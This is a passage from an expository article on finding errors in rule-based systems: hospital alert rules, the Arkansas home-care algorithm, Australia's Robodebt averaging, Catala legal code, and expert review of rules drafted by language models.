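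The wording of the request may have caused some of the errors. The researchers asked ChatGPT which patients the alert should *exclude*. One of the seven alerts warns doctors against giving live vaccines to people with weak immune systems, and ChatGPT proposed excluding patients on chemotherapy. Taken literally, that would switch off the warning for some of the people who need it most. The experts scored the idea 4.5 for usefulness and 2.6 for acceptability, presumably because chemotherapy was relevant but should trigger the alert, not suppress it. A human reviewer had correctly proposed adding chemotherapy as a criterion.

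The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a 2022 model that had no information about drugs approved after 2021, and today's models are far more capable. But one of the experts' common objections would apply to any model without access to the hospital's system. Someone had to decide which drug codes a suggestion such as "exclude patients on immunosuppressive therapy" covered before anyone could use it, and several of the silent failures began with a wrong list of codes.

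### Changes learned from past overrides

In a second method, Liu, McCoy and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on almost three million of the hospital's own alert firings from 2019 and 2020 to predict whether a user would accept an alert (*Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, 2024). Other programs then turned the model's patterns into readable rules, such as "if the patient is in a hospice, the user is unlikely to accept the breast cancer screening alert". The corresponding suggestion is to stop showing the alert for hospice patients.

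The researchers filtered these suggestions with several statistical tests. One estimates the probability that the true acceptance rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the screening alert fired 1,000 times for hospice patients and users accepted it 16 times. If we assume beforehand that every rate is equally likely, the true rate has a Beta(17, 985) distribution given these data, and the probability that it is 2% or lower is 0.782. The test requires a probability above 0.5, so this suggestion passes.

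After all the tests, 1,727 suggestions remained. The researchers compared them with changes the hospital had since made and asked clinicians about others. They classed 96 as helpful, and 76 of those fully or partly matched changes staff had already made. One helpful suggestion was to stop warning about ibuprofen-like drugs in pregnancy when the patient was on the postpartum ward. Together, the 96 changes would have prevented 9.3% of the alert firings. About 92% of that reduction came from two alerts, one about incomplete medication lists and another reminding staff to record that a patient had arrived in bed.

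The model learned when clinicians dismiss alerts, but not whether they are right to do so. One resulting proposal was to hide an urgent warning about suicidal patients from staff in one psychiatric department, who seldom accepted it. Clinicians rejected the idea because the department had no bearing on whether the warning was appropriate, and said that the staff might need retraining. A committee was divided over another proposal, to stop suggesting the overdose antidote naloxone when a patient renewed an opioid prescription. The committee kept the alert because Tennessee law strongly encourages prescribing naloxone. The method also learns only from alerts that appeared, so it could not have led to adding the code 7099 to the amiodarone rule.

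The researchers dated the earlier changes using a log that Vanderbilt's software has kept since 2019. Every day, the software compares each alert with the previous day's version and records the differences. A log like this would have shown the stray conditions in the lead rule within a day, even if the engineer had recorded nothing. It would probably not have shown the amiodarone failure, because the rule itself didn't change. People still have to supply the reasons for a change, which at Vanderbilt they enter in separate tracking software.

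### Work in 2025 and 2026

Later work still relied on human review. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic. Eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so a panel of more than thirty clinicians and technical staff could focus on a short list. The worst alert, which users overrode 99% of the time, told doctors to check a new patient's home medications, often before the pharmacist had finished their part of the check.

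Experts can interpret overrides differently. The panel attributed the 98% override rate of an alert about suicidal patients to poor design, because a past diagnosis such as depression could trigger it regardless of why the patient was admitted. Vanderbilt's clinicians, by contrast, had seen low acceptance of their own suicide alert as a reason to retrain staff. Four of the eight alerts the panel reviewed existed to meet regulatory requirements, so the hospital couldn't simply turn them off.

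In April 2023, an alert that warns when a patient's isolation doesn't match the infection suddenly became much more common. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviewers learned that the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask. Al Wahsh and colleagues call this a malfunction because they count any undesired result as one. Kassakian's group counted only alerts that didn't work as designed, and might have classed this alert as a false alarm. Because definitions differ, malfunction rates from different hospitals are hard to compare.

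Careful review before release doesn't always prevent problems either. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction*, a case report from February 2026, describes an alert that had passed through several committees. It fired 1,866 times in five days, users dismissed 91% of the messages, and the organization withdrew it within ten days. The report attributes the failure to gaps in testing, monitoring and consulting the people who would receive the alert. A new alert that never fired might have lasted much longer because its failure would have been harder to notice.

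Researchers continue to propose learning from overrides. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* suggests using generative AI to analyze them and improve alert logic, and *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using them to train clinical AI on what doctors prefer. Both ideas depend on separating overrides that correct a bad rule from those that reflect haste or habit. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) went further in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asking language models to draft entire rule sets for triage. There is still little evidence from practice. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, says that the main remedies for alert fatigue, including software that learns which alerts to suppress, have been shown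 only to be feasible at single sites.

In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, from October 2026, hospital doctors asked for flags that don't interrupt their work and for batches of alerts they could clear when they had time. One wanted to see only the alerts they had personally judged useful, instead of the same set as every other user. If a hospital allowed that, it would have to log each doctor's settings as well as its rules. Otherwise, nobody investigating a missed lead test could tell whether the rule had failed or the doctor had turned it off.

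## Benefit and tax rules: errors found by claimants and lawyers

A doctor can dismiss an alert they disagree with, but when a government calculates a benefit or debt by rule, the result is usually the decision, and the person affected can only appeal. Claimants seldom see the rules, but they know things that officials don't, such as how much help they need to get out of bed or what they earned in a particular fortnight. In Arkansas, claimants' complaints led a lawyer to two faults in the software that set their hours of care. In Australia, government lawyers identified the fault in a debt rule before the first debt notice went out, but the rule stayed in use for about four years.

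### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and frail older people at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. For years a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care to allow. Legal Aid of Arkansas' handout *ARChoices* describes how this changed. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions instead of about 30, but still chose the hours. From January 2016 a set of rules called Resource Utilization Groups sorted people into 23 groups based on the answers, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours.

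Only about 60 of the answers affected the result. The rules worked like a flowchart, so one answer could send a person down a different branch. If a nurse scored someone's need for help with a task as 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance"), that person could lose dozens of hours of care a month.

Brant Fries, a professor of health policy at the University of Michigan, had designed the method. The state decided how many hours each group would get, and a software company ran the calculation. Nobody at the state agency had a full view of the system. According to Legal Aid, the agency admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours.

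Nurses had wide discretion, and state officials thought their decisions were arbitrary and open to favoritism. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that federal regulators approved the new program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. But one woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not changed. When the agency reviewed the program in May 2016, it found that 47% of the people in it, or about 4,000, had lost hours. Others had gained hours, but the agency did not publish the size of the gains and losses.

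### One case worked by hand

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid, began to hear from people who had lost care and could not find out why. The nurses who had assessed them didn't know either. Although the rules filled only 16 pages, the agency's director for aging services and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one at the agency who could explain it. De Liban later told Axios, in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), that the agency had used the algorithm for more than a year and a half before anyone on its staff could explain it.

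In May 2016 De Liban sued in federal court on behalf of two of these people, Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs. Only then did the details of the method come out, and he went through them and listed results that made no sense. One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the foot had been amputated. De Liban also believed that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours by moving them into a different group, but Fries denied this.

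At the trial that October, Fries explained how the method worked. De Liban asked him whether he could work out a person's group himself from their assessment. Fries said he could, and went through the answers for Ethel Jacobs. His result did not match the state software's. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that Jacobs would get her hours back.

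Neither man would have found the fault alone. De Liban thought Jacobs's cut looked wrong, but he needed someone with the authority to say what the right answer was. Fries, who knew what the rules should produce, had no reason to check her case until De Liban asked. A regression test would not have caught the fault, because it compares new results with old ones from the same software, and this software had been wrong from the start.

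The litigation exposed two faults:

- The software company had installed a version of the method that did not take diabetes into account. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of the people in the program.
- The company had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. This produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours.

The company's president accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was a mistake. Fries did not consider the diabetes omission an error. New York also used the version without diabetes, and he called the choice between the versions marginal, although he thought the one with diabetes fitted Arkansas slightly better. Easterbrook and Nuseibeh define a mistake as something the person responsible would acknowledge, so only the cerebral palsy fault qualifies under their definition. The diabetes omission was a choice between two defensible rule sets,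 but the agency hadn't known it was making a choice.

The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that these problems surfaced only after people examined the code and its documentation. It advises lawyers to examine a method's assumptions separately from the software that carries it out, because either can be wrong. In a medical program, a domain expert would normally check the assumptions, but here the nurses, who best understood home care, had no part in choosing them.

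Ordinary appeals were a poor way to find the errors. At one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. A person with cerebral palsy could tell a hearing officer that 32 hours were too few, but could not have known that a programmer had miscoded the condition. When agency officials discussed how to remedy the coding error, some suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their claims, but a colleague argued that compensating them was the right thing to do.

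### What the courts ordered

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found that the agency had not properly notified Jacobs of the reasons for cutting her hours, and issued a permanent injunction on that point. It rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards, so the agency had to explain the cut better but did not have to improve its rules. Justia's docket for the case shows that in July the judge had protected Jacobs's hours until the trial but refused to stop the state from using its assessment tool.

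The agency began sending people a list of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, and then resumed using the algorithm. With this partial trace, a claimant can dispute a changed answer that is wrong, but she can't see which rule reduced her hours.

According to the docket, the court awarded $75,780 in fees for 378.9 hours of legal work, which gives an idea of what this kind of review costs. The money went to Legal Aid on behalf of Jacobs's estate, because she had died by then.

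De Liban brought a second case in state court in January 2017 for seven people, including Ledgerwood. They said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the agency from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it adopted the rule properly. The agency's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, so people had no real chance to object.

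The agency responded that week with an emergency rule that would have brought the algorithm back without public notice. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Griffen suspended this rule and found the agency in contempt of court. The Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding. In April 2019 it dismissed the main appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* (2019), because the agency had adopted a new rule and the lower court had lifted its ban. No court ever decided how many hours a person with a given condition should get.

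In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban gives much of the credit to press coverage, which he says compelled the state to fix the errors and led legislators to push for a different system. Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019) write in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* that nurses then regained modest discretion over hours, and that the state protected people with the most severe disabilities from some of the cuts. But they also report that about 30% of the people in the program were ineligible under the new assessment, although neither the eligibility criteria nor their conditions had changed. In 2023 the agency settled another lawsuit over home care cuts for $460,000 (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

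A federal court in Idaho went further than either Arkansas court. Richardson and colleagues report that it found the state's formula for disability services unconstitutionally arbitrary. It ordered the state to fix the formula, test it regularly and make sure people had someone to help them appeal. The settlement also required the state to consult the people who received the services, and its staff learned from them about problems throughout the program, most of which had little to do with the formula. In Oregon, lawyers investigating sudden cuts found that the state had written a 30% reduction for everybody into its assessment tool. The reduction was an unannounced budget decision, though anyone who read the code would have found it.

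### Robodebt's false premise

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023. It found that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which produced inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over a longer period, often the whole year. The scheme divided that income evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one.

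Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn up to $100 a fortnight and still receive the full benefit, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above that. (The real rates were more complicated.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. She is entitled to the full $500 each fortnight she claims and owes nothing.

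Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Averaging gives $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

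Suppose a man earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed the benefit for 13 fortnights and reported no earnings. He would actually owe $5,850. His tax record is identical to the woman's, so no calculation based on the annual figure can distinguish their cases, but payslips or bank statements can. The scheme made claimants responsible for finding these records and used averaged earnings if they didn't. Since the debts went back to the financial year 2010–11, the payslips could be many years old.

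The rule checkers in earlier sections would have found no error in this system, because its rules had no conflicts or gaps and its arithmetic was right. Knowledge-level debugging would have found the fault quickly if someone had put its true-or-false questions to the claimant. She did not earn $1,000 in that fortnight. The rule that produced this figure has one condition, that she earned $26,000 in the year, and that is true. A rule that draws a false conclusion from a true condition is wrong, so the fault is in the rule that spreads annual income evenly across fortnights.

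### Who objected to averaging

Government lawyers saw the problem in 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. In June, an internal paper at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, described the main features of the scheme without mentioning any legal obstacle. In October, the department raised the idea with the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law. Social Services asked its lawyers for advice, and in November they answered that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that Social Services had passed this advice on.

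Some of the officials developing the proposal also had doubts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was concerned that nobody had tested the proposal with policy experts, lawyers or people outside the government. Jason Ryman, a director there, agreed but felt time pressure to go ahead. Other officials told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some of them left the public service.

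According to passages of the report reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices, Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, knew that Social Services had told Human Services the plan would need a change in the law. The formal proposal that followed reversed that legal position without explanation. Morrison gave evidence that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice, which the commission rejected as untrue. He has denied any wrongdoing.

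The government announced the scheme in 2015 and expanded it in later budgets. Claimants began to challenge their debts once the notices went out. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many decisions and that several oversight agencies held inquiries, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each tribunal decision cancelled one person's debt but did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so the next claimant's lawyer might never hear of them. The department could have appealed to get a ruling with wider effect, but it accepted its losses and kept using averaging.

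The rule therefore survived for a different reason from the one in Arkansas. Officials understood it, but the lawyers who knew it was unlawful couldn't stop it, and those with the power to do so wanted the money they expected it to recover. In her preface to the report, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), Holmes writes of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to keep the lack of a legal basis from coming to light, which a procedure for finding errors in rules can't do much about.

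A court case ended the practice. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated from averaged income was not valid.

### Compensation and reform

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized. The government also agreed to pay $112 million to settle a class action. That settlement came before the Royal Commission, so it didn't account for what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers later reopened the case.

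On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a second settlement. SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions*, reports that about 125,000 people will share $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. Legal and other costs bring the settlement to $548.5 million. The scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion in all. The commission heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and no payment can make up for that harm.

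Under the existing rules, a compensation payment of several thousand dollars could have counted as income and reduced the recipient's benefits. Parliament passed an exemption in September 2026, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a site that tracks Australian legislation. The government also promised that the payments would be tax-free and expected to make them before the end of the year, as AAP News reports in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that financed the lawsuit has appealed over its share, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

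In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. One is that agencies should explain their automated decisions in plain language and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In Arkansas, this might have revealed the diabetes omission without a lawsuit. In Australia, where experts inside the government had already found the flaw, outside experts could have published it.

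### Writing code beside the law

Lawyers in both countries were checking rules that others had already put into use. With Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in *Catala* (2021), lawyers take part earlier, while the code is being written. A Catala program contains the full text of the law, with the code for each article directly below it. A lawyer and a programmer go through the text together. The lawyer explains what an article means, the programmer writes it as code, and both can check the code against the wording above it. If parliament amends an article, they know which lines to review.

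This arrangement also exposes code that has no legal basis. A programmer who wanted to divide annual income by 26 would have to put that line under an article, and the lawyer would ask which article supports it.

Laws tend to state a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. In most programming languages, the programmer has to merge them into one chain of conditions, so the code no longer follows the order of the text. Catala builds on the work of the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky, who argued that a logic of defaults, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies, represents statutes more faithfully.

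Suppose that a benefit law has these three articles:

1. Any payment that a claimant receives counts as income in full.
2. As an exception to Article 1, compensation from a court settlement does not count.
3. As an exception to Article 1, only half of a lump sum of more than $3,000 counts.

The code for the first two looks roughly like this:

```
label article_1
definition counted_income equals payment.amount

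exception article_1
definition counted_income
  under condition payment.is_settlement
  consequence equals $0
```

The formal definition of the language writes a rule with its exceptions as

⟨ *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ | *condition* :- *value* ⟩,

where each *e* is an exception, which can have exceptions of its own. To evaluate a rule, the program first evaluates all of its exceptions:

- If exactly one exception gives a value, that is the result.
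- If more than one gives a value, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If none does, the program checks the rule's own condition. If the condition is true, the result is the rule's value. If it is false, the rule gives no value.

If the program needs a value and no rule gives one, it stops with a different error, which points to a missing rule.

| Payment | Article 2 | Article 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
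| Wages of $1,000 | No value | No value | $1,000, from Article 1 |
| Settlement of $2,000 | $0 | No value | $0 |
| Inheritance of $3,800 | No value | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Settlement of $3,800, paid as a lump sum | $0 | $1,900 | Conflict error |

In the last row both exceptions apply, and the three articles don't determine which one prevails. A chain of conditions in an ordinary programming language would still have given an answer, based on whichever exception the programmer happened to put first. Single-conclusion ripple-down rules would too, because they try exceptions in order and stop at the first that fires. In Catala, someone has to make the choice openly. If the lawyer concludes that settlements should never count, the programmer makes Article 2 an exception to Article 3, and the result becomes $0.

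The lawyer may not be able to settle it, though. She can look for another provision or for evidence of what parliament intended, but if she finds neither, the law has a gap that only a court, the ministry or parliament can close. The error also appears only when a case triggers both exceptions, so the pair still needs good test cases.

Merigoux and his colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that the central steps in translating Catala into ordinary code preserve its meaning. This rules out one source of error, much as the soundness proof for simple rule engines does, but it doesn't show that the lawyer read the article correctly. They also applied Catala to part of the American income tax and to French family benefits, and found a bug in the official implementation of the French benefits.

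### French housing benefits

French housing benefits were a harder test, because their rules are spread over many articles of law and ministerial orders. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2023), in *Rules, Computation and Politics*, describe rebuilding the calculation from these texts and comparing it with the government's. They found several points where the official calculation diverged from the law. Their main concern is with choices that programmers made without anyone noticing that these were legal choices. Such a choice can raise or lower the benefit of every household in a certain situation, although no minister or judge has considered it.

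As in the Arkansas courtroom, two calculations of the same case give different results, and someone has to explain the difference. Fries could say which result followed from his method because he had designed it. The French researchers had no such authority over the law. The text may be ambiguous, or they may have misread it, so a divergence doesn't by itself prove that the government is wrong. But it shows a lawyer exactly where to look, which is much more than claimants in Arkansas had.

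### Reading the rules and changing them

| | Arkansas home care | Robodebt | French housing benefits in Catala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the rules | Fries and the software company, and De Liban once he had sued | Officials and government lawyers | The researchers, and anyone who learns to read the language |
| Who found the errors | Claimants, then De Liban and Fries | Government lawyers, later claimants and tribunal members | Researchers who compared the law with the official results |
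| Who could change the rules | The agency and the software company | Ministers and senior officials | The government, for real payments |

In Arkansas, the agency had the power to correct the rules but didn't understand them. The state restored Jacobs's hours almost immediately after the court heard the evidence, which suggests that ignorance was a large part of the problem, at least for the faults in the software. Publishing the 16 pages, with a few worked cases that claimants could compare with their own, would have been an inexpensive way to find those faults. It would not have settled how many hours each group deserved, which was as much a question of money as of care.

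Readable rules would have made less difference to Robodebt. Averaging takes one sentence to explain, and the lawyers at Social Services could see what was wrong with it without reading any code, but they had no way to make the department act on their objection. If the department had been required to publish the advice of November 2014 alongside the rule, or to appeal whenever a tribunal rejected the rule, the minister would have had to answer the objection years earlier.

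Catala makes a program's legal reasoning easier to inspect, but the researchers who coded the housing benefits could correct only their own version. The French tax authority, the DGFiP, has worked with Merigoux's institute, Inria, on coding the income tax in Catala. When the authority itself runs a program, a lawyer who finds a mistranslation of the law can get it corrected before the next tax bills go out. If she finds two exceptions that contradict each other, she has to take the question to the people who write the tax law.

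## Rules drafted by language models and reviewed by experts

A lawyer and a programmer write Catala code together, working through a statute article by article. A language model can draft rules from the same text in minutes, but people then have to find the incorrect ones.

Most of these projects follow the same sequence. A language model drafts rules from a document or from what it learned in training. A program tests whether the drafts are well formed and, in some systems, whether they contradict each other or fail on known cases. A domain expert accepts, edits or rejects each draft. A conventional inference engine then runs the approved rules, so the same facts always lead to the same conclusion, and each run leaves a trace of the rules applied.

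In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025) start from an expert's description of a business process. A language model turns the description into rules such as "an application can be canceled only after someone has created it", and generates questions for the expert about anything ambiguous. Other software checks the model's output, and the expert selects the plausible rules.

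Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, generate facts from a language model without a source document. Given a topic such as Plato, their program prompts a model for related concepts, then repeats the request for each new concept. It writes the answers as facts in Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog system checks the syntax. The researchers compared 250 lines from each of two models with reference works and found that 99.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lines and 99.6% of GPT-4.1's were correct. But the topics were famous people and events, and a line such as "the allegory of the cave is related to Plato" is hard to get wrong. A rule with conditions and exceptions can be wrong in many more ways.

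### A rule that mistook case numbers for quantities

*RuleChef* drafts rules that find and label items in text. In its main test, the rules had to mark personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, as someone would before anonymizing them. One rule finds a number after "no.", such as the court case number 1432/03, and labels it as a code.

Before it accepts a drafted pattern, the software checks that the pattern runs and doesn't match arbitrary text. It then tries the rules on texts that it has kept from the model. It measures *precision*, the share of a rule's matches that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the items in the text that the rules find. The *F1 score* combines the two:

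F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The software groups the errors it finds and asks the model for a patch. It keeps the patch only if F1 on the held-back texts doesn't fall or precision improves. For items with a regular format, such as dates and codes, a single draft scored 74.2 out of 100. Patching with this test raised the score to 83.5. Without the test, patching lowered it to 63.2, because the model fitted its rules to the errors it had seen.

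The model also drafted a rule for quantities. It matched only twice in the held-back texts and was right both times, a precision of 100%. But its pattern also fits numbers that merely look like fractions, including case numbers, so it conflicts with the case-number rule on "no. 1432/03". The case-number rule had a precision of 86% over 22 matches.

When two rules conflict, RuleChef first compares a priority stored with each rule. If the priorities are equal, the rule with the higher measured precision wins, after a discount for rules with few matches. The discount replaces the measured precision *p* with the lower end of its Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true precision:

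( *p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *n* is the number of matches and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. The quantity rule's 100% over two matches shrinks to 0.34. The case-number rule's 86% over 22 matches shrinks only to 0.67, so it wins, as it should.

However, precision only breaks ties, so the quantity rule would still win if it had the higher priority. If a decision mentions "1432/03" without "no.", only the quantity rule fires, so there is no conflict to resolve. F1 for quantities was only 5.7 on the test texts.

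The researchers then read the rules and wrote one-sentence feedback on three of them. For quantities, they told the model never to match patterns like 1432/03, because those are case numbers. The repair took 92 seconds.

| Type of item | Feedback given? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
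| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

The gain for quantities is too large to be chance, although 35.6 is still a poor score. The other changes are less certain because the experiment was a single run, and scores vary by about three points between repeated runs.

Even so, the fall for demographic details illustrates a risk. A ripple-down exception can affect only cases that reached one rule, but RuleChef's model may edit, add or delete any rule when it responds to a comment. An expert who corrects one rule therefore needs a regression test of all of them. The system's developers gave the feedback in this experiment, so the results don't show how well a court clerk would do.

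RuleChef can also use a second language model as a critic, whose comments enter through the same channel as a person's. Anyone investigating a bad rule later would need a record of whether each comment came from the model or a person.

### Sixty-one claims about software settings

*What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tested expert review on the problem of choosing settings for complex software. A database such as PostgreSQL has many settings, and trying a combination means running the system, which can be slow. The study allowed only 24 trials per run.

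For each of eight tasks, a model proposed up to ten claims about how the settings affect the results. Nine specialists, with between two and 30 years of experience, reviewed 61 claims in all:

- 47 were valid (77%);
- 8 needed modification (13%);
- 1 was invalid (2%);
- 5 left the specialist unsure (8%).

The rejected claim concerned fsync, a PostgreSQL setting that makes sure data reach the disk. The model's advice was to keep a second safeguard on when fsync is off, to reduce the risk of corrupted data. The specialist answered that this made no sense because someone who wants to reduce that risk wouldn't have turned fsync off.

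The specialists then answered follow-up questions by email. The model proposed settings based on the surviving claims, and if a promising proposal did badly, the specialist might be asked why. TEIRESIAS also used a concrete failure to draw out expert knowledge. After six to ten exchanges with each specialist, the researchers had 56 approved rules.

These rules didn't go into an inference engine. The researchers put them in the model's prompt, the model proposed four combinations of settings, and a search algorithm chose the remaining trials. The final score was the distance from the ideal on whichever goal came out worst:

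*D* = max |*uⱼ* − *zⱼ*|,

where *uⱼ* is the result for goal *j*, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and *zⱼ* is the best possible value. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Median *D*, flight software | Median *D*, life expectancy | Tasks in the best group (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with expert-reviewed rules | 0.1138 | 0.0821 | 7 |
| Model that checks proposals against its own rules | 0.1172 | 0.0821 | 5 |
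| Model without rules | 0.1239 | 0.1014 | 6 |
| EZR, a search algorithm with no language model | 0.1231 | 0.0966 | 7 |

Expert review improved typical results and reduced the number of very bad runs. Over 20 runs, the model with reviewed rules had a better median than both the model without rules and EZR on seven of the eight tasks, and tied on the other. The model that checked its own proposals had equally good medians on some tasks, but occasional poor runs made its average score worse. Someone who will run the system only once may care more about avoiding those runs than about a slightly better median.

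But EZR, which used no expert or language model, was in the best group just as often. (A method is in the best group if no other method did clearly better.) The study never gave the model the same 61 claims without review. Most of the approved rules were in the model's own words, so part of the improvement may have come from having any short list of rules, or from the follow-up questions.

A larger test without experts supports using an inference engine. Across 49 tasks, a model that wrote down rules before proposing settings was in the best group 36 times, as often as a model that wrote no rules. When it also checked each proposal against its rules, it was in the best group 44 times. A language model can state a sensible rule and then break it in the next step, whereas an inference engine applies every rule as written.

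### Two experts, two rule sets

Two of the specialists, both of whom had published in the area, reviewed the same claims about planning a software project. The first accepted six claims and modified two, which gave eight rules. The second accepted six and was unsure about two, which gave six rules.

One claim was that more changes to a project's requirements would raise its cost and leave teams idle. The second specialist accepted it, but the first said it depended on the change, since small ones are easy to absorb. The final rule included that condition.

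Both rule sets led to the same median score, 0.1239, compared with 0.1648 for the model without rules. Srinivasan and Menzies take this as a sign that experts can emphasize different valid relationships and still reach equally good results. That is plausible for this task, but the search algorithm ran another 16 trials after the model's proposals, which could correct a poor start. A hospital that runs a dosing rule has no later trials to correct it. If one expert limits the rule to adults and another doesn't, a child may get a different dose depending on who did the review.

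### When reviewers can read the model's reasons

*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) reports how well human annotators and language models judged whether one workplace concept is required for another. For example, verbal communication is required for mentoring, but written communication is not. Four annotators at Amazon had an F1 score of 0.68 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on 973 pairs of concepts. The best model scored 0.97 on a smaller test set.

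The model's higher score doesn't mean it understood the subject better. The annotators' score measures how well their first answers matched the consensus they reached later. They gave those first answers before agreeing on what "required" meant, and all four gave the same answer for only 22% of the pairs. After about 50 hours of discussion, they decided that it meant "always necessary". The model was given detailed instructions and 200 worked examples with the agreed answers. With only one sentence of instruction, the same model scored 0.76, which is a closer comparison.

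The model and the consensus disagreed on 16 test pairs. The original annotators reviewed these pairs again, now with the model's reasons, and agreed with the model on all 16. They spent about a minute on each pair, mostly reading, compared with four minutes in the earlier discussions.

Itoku and colleagues conclude that the model had found real mistakes, and they may well be right, since people do make errors over 973 pairs. But the reviewers read an argument for one side before they decided, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the model was right. Some of the three minutes they saved might otherwise have been spent thinking of objections. A better test would have shown them equally fluent reasons for both answers, without indicating which came from the model. The reviewers also saw only disagreements, so any error that the model shared with the consensus went unnoticed.

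### Rules for railway data

In 2019 a French high-speed train took a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. Investigators later recommended that railways use testing and formal proof to check the data for ETCS, the European train control system. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes such a project at the French company CLEARSY. Language models helped write the rules, and a *solver*, a program that tests whether logical statements hold, checks track data against them.

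The project's catalogue contains 147 rules from the official specifications. Only 43 can be checked with the track data alone. Many of the others concern how messages are encoded or how the computer on the train behaves. So far CLEARSY has 82 rules in formal notation, made up of 22 of the 43 and 60 engineering rules of its own. Claude drafted these rules, and engineers review them.

One rule requires *balises* (transponders between the rails) in the same group to be at least five meters apart. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a meter, so the rule must use 500. Some early drafts of distance rules used unscaled values. If a draft of this rule had 5 instead of 500, the solver would accept balises only five centimeters apart. Every step of its reasoning would be correct, and it would report no error.

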